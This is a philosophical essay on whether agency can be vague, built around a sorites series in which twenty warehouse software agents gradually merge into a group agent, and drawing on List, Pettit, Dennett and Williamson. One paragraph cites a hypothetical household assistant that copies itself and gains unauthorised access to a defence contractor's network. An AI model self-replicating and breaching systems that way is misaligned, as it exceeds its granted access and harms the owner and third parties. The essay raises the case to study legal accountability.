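# Whether agency can be vague

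## What it means for agency to be vague

An agent is something that acts. People and many animals are agents. Many philosophers and social scientists also count certain organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, as agents in their own right, with aims that need not match those of any one member. The people who happen to be walking down a street at noon do not make up an agent. Other collections are harder to classify. There may be a fact about whether such a collection is an agent that nobody can discover, or the question may have no definite answer. Philosophers call puzzles of this sort problems of vagueness and have studied them since antiquity, mostly with words such as "bald" and "heap".

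Suppose a retailer runs twenty warehouses and puts a software agent in charge of each. The agents pool their traffic data and agree on one delivery timetable, which each follows even on days when another route would suit its own warehouse better. But each orders stock separately, using its own forecast to meet its own target, and two of them sometimes bid against each other for the same pallets. Each of the twenty is plainly an agent. The group also looks like an agent when it plans deliveries but not when it buys stock, and an engineer who has read every message between the programs may still not know whether the group is one.

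Real collections can be just as hard to classify. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that built up shared conventions and roles over a message board, although their developers had meant them to work separately. He says the result had "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

### Agents and group agents

An agent, as defined here, is a system that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue its goals. The philosopher Christian List gives this definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The definition doesn't mention a body or consciousness, so a robot or a company can meet it.

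A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, not just a set of interacting agents. List counts a collective as an agent if we cannot make sense of its behaviour without treating it as one. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. By contrast, nobody explains the behaviour of pedestrians on a street by attributing a joint aim to them. Cooperation is not enough for group agency either. List holds that when workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, the individuals remain the only agents, even if they share certain intentions. But a company with internal quarrels is still an agent if its overall behaviour makes sense only in light of the company's aims.

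The warehouse programs pass this test in part. A group aim of cheap delivery explains why a program follows the timetable even when this is worse for its own warehouse, but it doesn't explain the purchasing, where the programs get in each other's way. The definition doesn't specify how much of the behaviour a group aim has to explain. A stricter account would not remove the difficulty. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that anyone who treats an agent's representations as real internal states, and not just as a pattern in its behaviour, should also require some unity of purpose. The warehouse programs have some unity of purpose, so it would still be unclear whether they have enough to count as an agent.

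A few philosophers would call the set a clear non-agent because they think no group is ever an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts Manuel Velasquez's objection that actions always originate in a group's members. He holds that only individual persons have minds in which intentions literally reside, and that a company has intentions in an "as if" sense at most. The puzzle about in-between groups arises for anyone who grants that some collections are agents and others are not.

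### Borderline cases and the sorites series

A man with 100,000 hairs on his head is not bald, and a man with none is. Competent speakers hesitate to call some men in between either bald or not bald, even when they can see the scalp and could count the hairs. These men are borderline cases of "bald", meaning that even someone who knows all the ordinary facts about them would find it unclear whether the word applies. A term is vague when it has possible borderline cases, even if it has no actual ones. "Bald" would still be vague if every man alive had either thick hair or none, and "agent" could be vague even if every collection now in existence were clearly an agent or clearly not one.

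Philosophers use "determinately" to mark the clear cases. A man is determinately bald when he is bald and not a borderline case. A borderline man is neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald. This usage leaves open what makes him borderline. Someone can adopt it while believing that he really is bald and that nobody could ever know it.

Now imagine a row of men in which the first has 100,000 hairs, each man after him has one hair fewer, and the last has none. This is a sorites series, a row of cases that runs between a clear instance and a clear non-instance by steps too small to seem to matter. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, the example in the oldest version of the puzzle, which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the cases must lie along a dimension that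 decides whether the term applies, which for "bald" is roughly the number of hairs. The word also appears to have a feature that philosophers, following Crispin Wright, call tolerance: a small enough change never alters whether the term applies. Plucking one hair does not make a man bald. But tolerance leads to trouble in three lines:

1. A man with 100,000 hairs is not bald.
2. For every number *n* from 1 to 100,000, if a man with *n* hairs is not bald, then a man with *n* − 1 hairs is not bald.
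3. Therefore, a man with no hairs is not bald.

The conclusion is false, the first premise is true, and the reasoning looks valid, which leaves only the middle premise to deny. That premise states the tolerance of "bald". In classical logic, denying it means accepting that for some number *n*, a man with *n* hairs is not bald and a man with *n* − 1 hairs is. The row would then contain a cutoff, with a single hair separating the first bald man from the man before him. Most people find this incredible. Putting a zone of borderline men between the bald and the rest doesn't help much, because the row seems to contain no first borderline man either. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness.

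The same argument applies to "agent". Engineers could connect twenty separate programs a little more tightly at each of many stages until the programs clearly formed a group agent, and no single stage would seem to have created it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a parallel series in which two separate minds become one as the connections between them slowly increase. They would find it surprising if one small increase in connectivity ever made the difference between two minds and one.

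### Five things that resemble vagueness

Many questions about agency are hard for reasons other than vagueness, most often because we are ignorant of some fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. For example, a boy may look like a borderline case of obesity until his mother calculates his body mass index. Similarly, someone who only watches the retailer's lorries cannot tell whether a hidden central program sets all twenty purchasing targets, but could find out from the logs. If doubt remains after they read the logs, vagueness is a possible explanation. Some philosophers hold that vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, but they mean ignorance of where the cutoff lies, which the logs would not show.

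A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and "agent" has several. Bleach is a cleaning agent because it brings about changes, though it has no goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes this very broad sense, in which agents are virtually everywhere, from a narrower one that involves intentional action. It also discusses simple organisms that may act without any mental representations, which would make them agents in a weaker sense than the working definition. In engineering, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of execution. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency because an entity's actions can have legal consequences even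 if it doesn't meet the demanding standard for a moral agent.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense he means, but this doesn't get rid of borderline cases, because the sense he picks will have them too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because "tall" could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm". It adds that these precise readings are very close together, unlike the two meanings of "bat". This difference matters more than whether vagueness is called a form of ambiguity, because people who say "bat" nearly always mean either the animal or the club, while people who say "tall" have hardly ever chosen between 185 and 186 cm.

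How many agents we count can also depend on context. A competition authority investigating a cartel might treat the twenty programs as one actor, while a technician who has to restart one of them treats them as twenty. "Tall" works the same way, since a man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But some men are borderline tall for a jockey. Likewise, even once the authority's purposes are fixed, a somewhat more loosely connected set of programs may be a borderline case of one actor.

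Agents also differ in how much they have of the features that make them agents. A crow plans less far ahead than a person, but on most views both are clearly agents. A feature that comes in degrees need not produce borderline cases, because a term can pick out an exact point on the scale, as "taller than 173 cm" does. Fourie reports several accounts, including Luciano Floridi's, on which agency lies on a spectrum. On such an account, a system's degree of agency is how much of some agency-making feature it has. Whether the word "agent" has a sharp cutoff on that spectrum is a separate question.

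Finally, agency has several dimensions. According to Fourie's summary, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe AI systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system can score high on one of these and low on another. Groups vary in the same way, since one set of programs may share all its information but no goals, while another shares its goals but no information. The two sets are hard to rank, but that alone doesn't make "agent" vague, because a definition could require an exact score on every dimension. Ordinary usage doesn't supply such a definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that vagueness often concerns which features count and how to weigh them, as well as where to set a threshold. A word with many dimensions can therefore be vague in more ways.

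### Whether, which and how many

It can be vague whether a collective is an agent, which members belong to it, and how many agents are present. One of these can be vague when another is not.

A company may be a clear case of an agent while a contractor who works there two days a week is a borderline member. Grinbaum notes that the collective on the message board had changing membership and porous boundaries. Some theories tie membership closely to agency. According to *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, an article in *Synthese*, a group must be an individual, distinct from its environment and from other systems, before it can be an agent, and the processes that make it up must actively sustain it. A group with no boundary would fail that condition, but one with a blurred boundary might still meet it, just as a cloud can exist even if no one can say whether every droplet is part of it.

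The number of agents matters a good deal in law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, consults another company's model, and sends out many small, cheap programs. Months later, the owner learns that one or more of these systems gained unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small programs count separately or as parts of something larger. They argue that penalising the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the damage. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers one way to count agents, which is to look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires to them, without slicing the system "too finely", an expression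 that is itself vague.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson go further and describe a case in which they think there is no determinate number of persons. Two hundred humanoid robots on a planet share their processing with a computer in orbit. If the links are thin, the system contains 201 minds, and if the links are fast and direct enough, it contains one. In the intermediate case, the system is determinately at least one person, but the number of persons is indeterminate. They write about minds and persons, and agents could differ from both. Still, the example shows how a count might be vague even when there is clearly something to count.

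The count is simpler in the warehouse case. Each program is an agent whether or not the set is, so there are twenty agents if the set is not an agent and twenty-one if it is. The number is in doubt only because it is in doubt whether the set is an agent. The membership question also depends on this, since nobody can list the members of a group agent that does not exist. The basic question is thus whether a collection is an agent, and the three main theories of vagueness imply different answers in borderline cases. On most versions of these theories, vagueness comes from our words or our knowledge, though some philosophers think the world itself can be vague.

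According to epistemicism, "agent" has a sharp cutoff that we cannot know, so the warehouse set either is or is not an agent, and nobody can find out which. According to supervaluationism, there are many acceptable ways to make "agent" precise, called precisifications, and a sentence is true only when it is true on all of them. "The warehouse set is an agent" is therefore neither true nor false if it is true on some precisifications and false on others. According to degree theories, that sentence has a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

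## From separate systems to one group agent, step by step

The warehouse programs are one collection that is hard to classify. To test the theories of vagueness on agency, we need a series of collections in which each differs only slightly from its neighbours and the two ends are clear cases.

### The coupling series

Suppose the twenty programs make a thousand kinds of decision between them, such as how much bottled water to order, which carrier takes returns and when to discount garden furniture. Each kind comes up equally often. At stage 0, every program decides everything alone, using its own forecasts and targets. At stage 1, engineers move one kind of decision to a common record. For that kind, all twenty programs send in their judgments and priorities, a fixed rule combines them, and every program acts on the result. The rule never lets two entries in the record contradict each other.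 The engineers move one more kind of decision at each later stage. At stage *k*, the programs settle *k*/1,000 of their decisions through the record, and at stage 1,000 they settle all of them that way.

Nothing else changes along the series. The programs keep the same hardware and always accurately report what they calculate. The engineers move the decisions in a mixed order so that no single stage transfers all the important ones.

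At stage 0 there are twenty agents and no group agent. The programs affect one another, for instance by bidding for the same pallets, but their individual aims fully explain what they do. At stage 1,000 the collection is a group agent by List's test, because every program acts on a shared picture of the stock and shared goals, sometimes against its own forecast, and only the group's aims explain this. The collection is an agent whether the programs are still agents too, which makes twenty-one, or have become mere parts of it, which leaves one.

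### The argument in symbols

Let A(*k*) stand for "at stage *k*, the twenty programs together are an agent". The paradox is then:

1. A(1000).
2. For every *k* from 1 to 1,000, if A(*k*), then A(*k* − 1).
3. Therefore, A(0).

Substituting 1,000 for *k* in the second line gives "if A(1000), then A(999)". Since A(1000) is true, A(999) follows. The same step then gives A(998), and after a thousand steps we reach A(0). But A(0) is false, so we cannot accept A(1000), not-A(0) and the tolerance premise together.

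The argument also works from the bottom up. "If A(*k*), then A(*k* − 1)" is equivalent to "if not A(*k* − 1), then not A(*k*)", so someone who starts from not-A(0) can reach not-A(1000). One can therefore use the same premise to conclude that every stage is an agent or that none is, depending on where one starts.

*From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics* (2025) lists several forms of the paradox, including the conditional, mathematical induction and line-drawing forms. The conditional form replaces the general premise with a thousand separate statements, one for each step. The line-drawing form takes the two ends of the series as given and concludes that a line lies somewhere between them.

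That conclusion follows in classical logic, where A(*k*) is either true or false at each stage. The set of numbers of the stages at which it is true contains 1,000, so it isn't empty. It therefore has a smallest member, *m*, because every non-empty set of whole numbers from 0 upwards has one. *m* cannot be 0, because A(0) is false. So A(*m*) is true, A(*m* − 1) is false, and *m* is the first agent stage.

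The proof provides no information about the value of *m*. If *m* were 413 and the engineers moved the choice of returns carrier at that stage, sharing this one choice would have created a new agent. In the ancient version of the puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, a questioner added grains of wheat one at a time and asked whether there was a heap yet. The person answering eventually had to say yes and explain why that grain made the difference. An engineer asked at every stage whether there is a new agent yet would face the same problem.

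### Adding members instead of connections

Engineers could also build the group by adding members. They would start with one program that settles everything through the record, then add others one at a time, each fully coupled from the moment it joins. Let B(*n*) stand for "the *n* programs together are a group agent".

B(1) is false, because a group needs at least two members. Lewis-Martin's *What kinds of groups are group agents?* describes a house-painting business in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting. Neither can carry on without the other's work, so the business may be a group agent with two members. If John leaves and Jane takes over his job, the group agent is gone and Jane is working for herself, even if customers notice no change. If two fully coupled programs are a clear case of a group agent, the lower end of this series has a known cutoff and no borderline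 cases. But that cutoff comes from the word "group". Jane is an agent before and after John leaves, so the example doesn't show that "agent" is sharp.

The membership series can also cross the boundary twice. A record can check only so many entries for conflicts in a given time. If the engineers keep adding programs, the record falls behind, and some programs act on old entries while others act on new ones. With several thousand members, the collection may be a crowd again. B(*n*) is then false at 1, true at 20 and false at 5,000. By the same reasoning as before, classical logic implies that for some *n*, *n* programs form a group agent but *n* + 1 do not. This upper boundary looks vague, since one extra program slows the record only slightly. Position in the series doesn't measure agency, because adding members helps up to a point and then does harm.

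### Where different accounts say agency begins

Whether a small step matters depends on what makes something an agent, and philosophers disagree about that. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, bases his account on prediction. We treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy, and we use it to predict a chess computer's moves. He holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" this way really has beliefs and desires.

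Dennett illustrates the lower end of the range with a thermostat, which could have half a dozen beliefs at most. He then imagines engineers improving it. They give it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It starts choosing its own fuel and buying from the cheapest reliable dealer. The original device's internal states would have served equally well if it had been connected to a water tank instead of a boiler, but the improved device is suited to hardly any job except heating rooms. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to represent the world. He thinks the difference is one of degree, though a very great one.

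On this account, the steps of the coupling series are tolerant. Treating the programs as one rational agent helps us predict about one decision in a hundred at stage 10 and nearly all decisions at stage 990, with each stage adding a thousandth of the total. Dennett gives no figure for "reliably and voluminously", and any figure seems hard to justify.

Dennett can deny A(0), because his account need not make everything an agent. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett argues that it gives us no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Similarly, we could say that the group at stage 0 "wants" whatever the twenty programs end up doing, but only after predicting the programs one by one.

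Another worry is that agency would depend on who is looking. An engineer who can simulate every program has no need to treat them as one agent, even at stage 1,000. Dennett replies to a similar objection by imagining Martians who can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. The engineer could likewise miss that a quite different program could replace any of the twenty without changing the group's course. Dennett holds that we are free to choose whether to treat something as an agent, but that how well doing so works is an objective fact. He also allows that two rival interpretations of one person's beliefs might be about equally good, and better than any other.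 His point is about which beliefs a person has, but something similar could happen near the middle of the coupling series, where treating the programs as one agent and treating them as twenty might predict their behaviour about equally well.

List and Pettit build on Dennett's approach but require more of a group. As Moen sets out in *Redundant Group Agency*, their three standards of rationality require an agent to act on its attitudes, keep them consistent with one another, and make sure as far as possible that its beliefs are true. Doing one thing together is not enough to make a group an agent. List and Pettit deny that bystanders who form a human chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer are an agent, because the chain has no single system of belief and desire from which we could predict what it would do next. The twenty programs share one kind of decision at stage 1 and a thousand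 kinds at stage 1,000, and the account does not settle how many they must share to have a single system.

More recently, Pettit (2023) has divided group agency into five elements: flexible purposes, the acquiescence of individual members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. To authorise a voice, founders can sign a charter at a precise moment. But signing creates an agent only if the members go along with it afterwards, which they may do to varying degrees.

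Pettit's theory also raises a puzzle about how group agents start. He holds that a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, and Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how the set could undertake this without already being an agent. The problem does not arise in the coupling series, because engineers join the systems. When people organise themselves, a gradual beginning might make the problem less severe, because a partly organised group could help organise the rest.

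Lewis-Martin's account differs most from the others because it does not require a group to have mental states. It treats agents as autonomous systems, meaning systems that are both operationally closed and precarious. A system is operationally closed when its processes sustain one another, as when process X sustains Y, Y sustains Z, and Z sustains X. It is precarious when any of these processes would stop or run down without the others. A university is autonomous in this sense because teaching, administration and enrolment all depend on one another. Two people who merely agree to paint a house together are not an autonomous system, because one could finish the job if the other were injured. Autonomy makes a system a distinct individual, but an agent must also act on its surroundings according to goals or norms.

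Operational closure requires a loop, such as X sustaining Y, Y sustaining Z, and Z sustaining X. In a series that adds links one at a time, the step that closes the loop is sharp only if we have already decided how much support counts as sustaining, because support comes in degrees. If the common record fails at stage 1, each program loses a thousandth of its guidance and carries on, whereas if it fails at stage 1,000, they all stop. Somewhere in between, a failure of the record starts to count as making the programs run down, but no particular stage seems to be the point where this happens.

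Lewis-Martin also disagrees with List and Pettit about the rescuers. He counts the human chain as a group agent for as long as it lasts, since it has a clear purpose and breaks if someone in the middle loses their grip. The chain is therefore a disputed case but not necessarily a borderline one, because it might be clearly a group agent on one theory and clearly not on the other.

### Consistency is sharp, but "consistent enough" is not

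The common record has to combine the judgments of twenty programs, and a simple majority vote doesn't always work. This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, can arise with only three programs. Suppose three programs vote on whether the port depot will be open on Monday (P), whether lorries will be free on Monday (Q), and whether both are true (P-and-Q).

| | P | Q | P-and-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
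| Member 1 | true | true | true |
| Member 2 | true | false | false |
| Member 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Every member is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects P-and-Q. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes will meet this problem and must solve it by reasoning at the group level. One solution, the premise-based procedure, takes the majority's views on P and Q and derives the rest. The group then accepts P-and-Q, which two of its three members reject. The conclusion-based procedure keeps the majority's rejection of P-and-Q, so the group must give up P or Q, though the procedure doesn't determine which. Members can also discuss the inconsistent result and change their votes. List and Pettit take such departures from the members' views as evidence that the group has a mind of its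 own.

Moen objects that these procedures encourage members to lie. In the table, Member 2 thinks the depot will be open. If his main concern is to stop the group from planning a Monday delivery, he can vote that it will be closed. Under the premise-based procedure, the group then rejects P, and with it P-and-Q. If the depot does open, the group has a false belief that most of its members did not share. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents reliably predicts their behavior only under ideal circumstances. The honest programs in the coupling series meet that condition, so stage 1,000 can serve as a clear case. A real committee might fail to be an agent even if it settled everything through a common procedure. Since its members could lie more or less often, honesty could give rise to a sorites series too.

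The discursive dilemma also shows that consistency, which agency depends on, can have a sharp boundary. A record that accepts P, accepts Q and rejects P-and-Q is inconsistent, and changing any one of those three entries makes it consistent.

But no plausible account requires an agent to be consistent about everything all the time. Dennett points out that no person is perfectly rational, and people sometimes seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A company whose files contradict each other for one hour a year is still an agent, but if they contradict each other on half of all matters, we can no longer say what the company believes. We could get from the first case to the second by adding one contradiction at a time, and no single contradiction seems to end the company's agency. Agency requires a system to be consistent enough over time, and this is vague in several ways because contradictions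 vary in number, duration and importance.

In the coupling series, the record is consistent at every stage, but it covers more of the programs' behaviour at later stages. If a group agent had to guarantee consistency across everything it does, the cutoff would be exactly stage 1,000, and the reason for it would be easy to state. But by the same requirement, a retailer that let one branch choose its own brand of coffee would not be an agent, even if all its other decisions served a common plan.

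### Four verdicts on the series

Either no stage in a series like this one is an agent, or every stage is, or there is a sharp line between the stages that are agents and those that aren't, or it is indeterminate whether some stages are agents. This list is adapted from the one Schwitzgebel (2023) gives for conscious systems in *Borderline consciousness*.

Velasquez would say that no stage is an agent, since he denies that groups ever are. This blocks the argument at its first line, but the argument can be restated with "as-if agent" in place of "agent", because the programs at stage 0 presumably lack even the "as if" intentions that he allows a company. The same vagueness arises for individual humans, who develop from a fertilised egg by small steps. It is no easier there to find the first moment at which there is an agent.

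The opposite verdict, that every stage is an agent, means accepting A(0). Twenty programs that compete for pallets and share nothing would make up an agent, and so, it seems, would the pedestrians on a street. Dennett's reply about the lectern applies here, since calling such a collection an agent doesn't help us predict anything about it. A milder view, on which even a little coupling makes a very slight agent, still draws a sharp line between stage 0 and stage 1. On that view, two shopkeepers who agreed only on a closing time would make up a very slight agent.

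Apart from the two ends, the most natural place for a sharp line is stage 501, the first at which the programs settle more than half of their decisions together. But that depends on counting decisions by how often they come up. If the engineers weighted them by the money at stake, the halfway point would probably fall at a different stage, and nothing about agency makes one method better than the other. A defender of a sharp line can reply that the true cutoff need not fall at a natural place, or at one we could ever discover.

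The fourth and remaining verdict is that some stages are indeterminate. It fits the way people react to the series, and the accounts of Dennett, List and Pettit, and Lewis-Martin all leave room for it. This verdict excludes a sharp line between stages that are agents and stages that are not. An epistemicist also accepts borderline stages, but he means stages whose status nobody can know, and he believes that there is a sharp line. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, also separate indeterminacy from intermediacy. The number of conscious subjects in a system might be exactly 0.3589, which would be intermediate but fully determinate, or it might be neither determinately zero nor determinately one. Likewise, someone who says that stage 500 is exactly half an agent is giving a precise answer, not saying that there is no fact about whether it is an agent.

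### Whether a sudden jump would remove the borderline cases

In the series so far, the group's behaviour changes smoothly as coupling rises, but it could instead change abruptly. Suppose that up to stage 600 the programs get in each other's way about as often as at stage 0, and that by stage 620 they have almost stopped. Anyone looking for a sharp line would want to put it between those two stages.

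A jump like this would leave about twenty stages in doubt instead of several hundred, because the stages well below 600 would be clear non-agents and those above 620 would be clear agents. But the engineers could divide those twenty stages into smaller ones, for example by moving a kind of decision to the record for one product or one warehouse at a time. The finer series would probably include a group whose members get in each other's way about half as often as before. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make the same point about consciousness. Outside quantum physics, a close look at even sudden transitions, such as water freezing at zero degrees or an overloaded beam snapping, reveals intermediate states.

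"Agent" would be precise only if every possible route from separate systems to a group agent involved a jump, with no borderline stage. If a single digital switch took a collection of programs all the way from disorder to unity, that route would have no borderline stage, except perhaps while messages spread. But engineers could build a different collection that settled halfway between the two.

A jump could influence where speakers draw the line, but it gives a word a boundary only if it is a jump in the feature the word describes. Water freezes at a definite temperature, and we call it "ice" only once it has frozen. Water also boils at a definite temperature, but "hot" has no cutoff there because boiling is not a jump in temperature. Numerical scores of collective agency might locate a jump in coordination, but whether that is also a jump in agency depends on what agency requires.

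### Free will as a model

Philosophers have seldom argued at length that "agent" is vague, but the literature on free will contains a model for such an argument. In *"Free Will" is Vague*, Amaya argues in two steps that the predicate "is free" has borderline cases when applied to decisions and actions.

He first argues that the conditions that make an action free come in degrees. On one common view, a person acts freely only if he could have done otherwise, and doing otherwise is harder for someone with a compulsion than for someone with good self-control. On another view, acting freely requires a capacity to recognise and respond to reasons, which people also have to different degrees.

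The next step is that no point on these scales is the right place for a threshold. Some conditions have a precise scale but no significant point on it. If freedom requires that earlier events did not settle the choice, the scale is how probable the choice was beforehand. A probability near 0.5 makes the choice look like chance, and one near 0 or 1 leaves hardly any real alternative. Amaya quotes John Fischer, who thinks our status as agents should not depend on whether a probability is 0.99 or 1.0. Other distinctions seem significant but have no precise scale. For example, the difference between moral and merely prudential reasons clearly matters, but someone can respond to moral reasons more or less well, and there is no exact point at which they respond well enough.

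One objection is that a property need not come in degrees just because its grounds do. College applicants have stronger and weaker records, but each is either admitted or not. Amaya replies that the objection would succeed only if there were a sharp threshold. Perhaps all adults are equally adult, but "adult" is still vague because it is unclear when a child becomes one.

Both steps carry over to agency. The share of decisions that the programs settle together has a precise scale, but none of its thousand steps seems significant. Nobody has a precise scale for unity of purpose, which does seem significant. The argument is a little weaker for agency in one respect, because some conditions on group agents, such as having at least two members, do have principled thresholds, and a philosopher who wants a sharp cutoff might hope to find more of them. In both cases, the second step shows that we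 have found no principled threshold. An epistemicist can accept this and still insist that there is a cutoff.

Amaya then uses his conclusion to diagnose a well-known argument against compatibilism, the view that a decision can be free even if earlier causes made it inevitable. Derk Pereboom's argument uses four cases in which a man called Plum decides to kill someone. In the first, scientists manipulate Plum's brain at the moment of decision, and in the second, they did so long before. In the third, his community's training practices lead him to the decision, and in the fourth, he has an ordinary history in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom says that Plum is not free in the first case, finds no significant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that he is not free in the fourth. Michael McKenna, defending compatibilism, starts from the view that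 Plum is free in the fourth case and argues back to the first, concluding that he is free in all four.

According to Amaya, both rely on the vagueness of "free". Each treats a small difference as no difference, and doing this repeatedly can lead from truth to falsehood. This happens in the coupling series, where one can use the same premise to argue down to A(0) or up to not-A(1000). Pereboom denies that his cases form a sorites series, because he thinks nothing that could matter to responsibility varies between them. Amaya agrees that earlier causes determine Plum's decision equally in all four cases, but says that the outside influence on him varies by degrees. He cites work by Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney, who found that people judge someone less free when only that person is determined than when everyone is, and he asks how many people would have to be determined before the judgment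 changed. Those who think the four cases are exactly alike in everything relevant to freedom can reject his diagnosis.

Arguments about group agency can go wrong in the same way. Someone might start with a tightly run company, find no important difference between it and a slightly looser one, and repeat this step until a trade association or a market counts as an agent. A sceptic could start with the market and work back until even the company doesn't count as one. To classify a group by comparing it with a clear case, we need to know that the differences between them don't add up to anything important, which a chain of small steps cannot show.

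Amaya notes that compatibilists could also respond as epistemicists. They could say that outside causes stop taking away Plum's freedom at an exact point in Pereboom's series, but that nobody can know where, because a belief about a case so near that point could too easily have been false. Someone who accepts that the coupling series has a first agent stage can give the same explanation for why nobody can know the value of *m*.

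## Epistemicism and the hidden cutoff

Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, summarises his case for it in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997). If he is right, some stage in the coupling series is the first that counts as an agent, but nobody can ever identify it. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that anyone who holds this must give a reason to believe that such cutoffs exist, and explain why we cannot locate them or even form a clear idea of what locating one would involve. Wright is a critic, but he thinks strong answers on both points would make epistemicism very competitive, because its rivals are technically cumbersome.

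### Why every stage either is or is not an agent

Suppose that stage 440 is a borderline case. Someone who thinks the question has no answer there will want to say that "the programs together are an agent" is neither true nor false. Williamson argues that this leads to a contradiction. Let P be the sentence "at stage 440, the programs together are an agent". Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, lay out his argument in steps like these:

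1. Neither "P" nor "not P" is true.
2. "P" is true if and only if P.
3. "Not P" is true if and only if not P.
4. Therefore, it is not the case that either P or not P.
5. Therefore, not P, and not not P.

Line 1 states the claim being tested, and it treats a sentence as false when its negation is true. Lines 2 and 3 apply the principle, associated with the logician Alfred Tarski, that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. Line 4 replaces each statement about truth in line 1 with its equivalent. Line 5 follows because denying "either this or that" means denying both, and the result is a contradiction. So nobody can consistently say that P is neither true nor false. Classical logic also gives us "either P or not P", so by lines 2 and 3, either P or its negation is true. Philosophers call this principle bivalence. If it holds at all 1,001 stages, there is a first agent stage.

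Pelletier and Stainton reply that denying bivalence is complicated but not absurd. A logician who adds a third value, "indeterminate", can choose between two kinds of "not". On the first, "not P" is true whenever P is false or indeterminate. If P is indeterminate, "not P" is therefore true and line 1 is false. On the second, the negation of an indeterminate sentence is also indeterminate. Line 2 then fails, because P is indeterminate while "'P' is true" is false. They argue that only someone who already accepts bivalence would grant line 2 in full.

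Williamson answers that a sentence that says the programs are an agent is true as long as they are an agent. He allows that a sentence can lack a truth value when it fails to say anything, but denies that borderline sentences fail in this way. Kennedy (2006) reports his comparison in *Model-theoretic Vagueness vs. Epistemic Vagueness*. Suppose the earth is a borderline case of "close to the sun". We still understand the claim that it would be close to the sun if its orbit lay between those of Venus and Mercury. But it makes little sense to say we could see the thirteenth planet if the air were clearer, since there is no thirteenth planet. The comparison shows that borderline sentences have a meaning, but not that their meaning settles a truth value in every case, which the critics doubt.

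In *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) argues that the case for ignorance doesn't need a principle about truth. Either the programs at stage 440 are an agent or they are not. We know neither that they are nor that they are not. So whichever is the case, we don't know it. To avoid this conclusion, a critic must reject "either they are an agent or they are not" or deny that we lack knowledge in borderline cases.

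Williamson also imagines cooperative speakers who know everything. Suppose we tell several of them, at each stage, to say "yes" if and only if the programs are an agent. If they all comply, they say "yes" at the same stages, so there must be a stage at which they all start. Dorr objects that in a borderline case it is also borderline whether a speaker has complied. A cooperative speaker might then mumble or apologise, and we have no reason to expect them all to react alike.

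Other theories may need hidden boundaries too. Suppose "agent" is true of the late stages, false of the early ones, and neither true nor false of those in between. MacFarlane points out in *How to Resist Epistemicism* (2019) that there would then be a first stage of which it is true, and we couldn't find that stage either. If truth comes in degrees, there is also a first stage at which "the programs are an agent" is completely true. A theorist who gives up bivalence only to avoid hidden boundaries therefore gains nothing. MacFarlane rejects hidden boundaries of every kind.

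### Why nobody can find the cutoff

Suppose you can judge the height of a tree by eye to within a metre. You judge that a tree is over ten metres tall, and it is 10.2 metres. You are right, but you would have said the same of a tree slightly under ten metres, so you were lucky and didn't know. Williamson holds that inexact knowledge requires a margin for error. In the coupling series, this means someone can know that a stage is an agent only if every stage within the margin is an agent too.

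Suppose, for illustration, that the programs first become an agent at stage 437 and that judgment is reliable only to within 20 stages. The lowest stage at which anyone can know that the programs are an agent is 457, because the margin of error reaches down to 437. At stage 456 it reaches down to 436, where the programs are not an agent. The highest stage at which anyone can know that they are not an agent is 416, because the margin reaches up to 436.

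| Stages | Are the programs an agent? | Can anyone know? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 416 | No | Yes |
| 417 to 436 | No | No |
| 437 to 456 | Yes | No |
| 457 to 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

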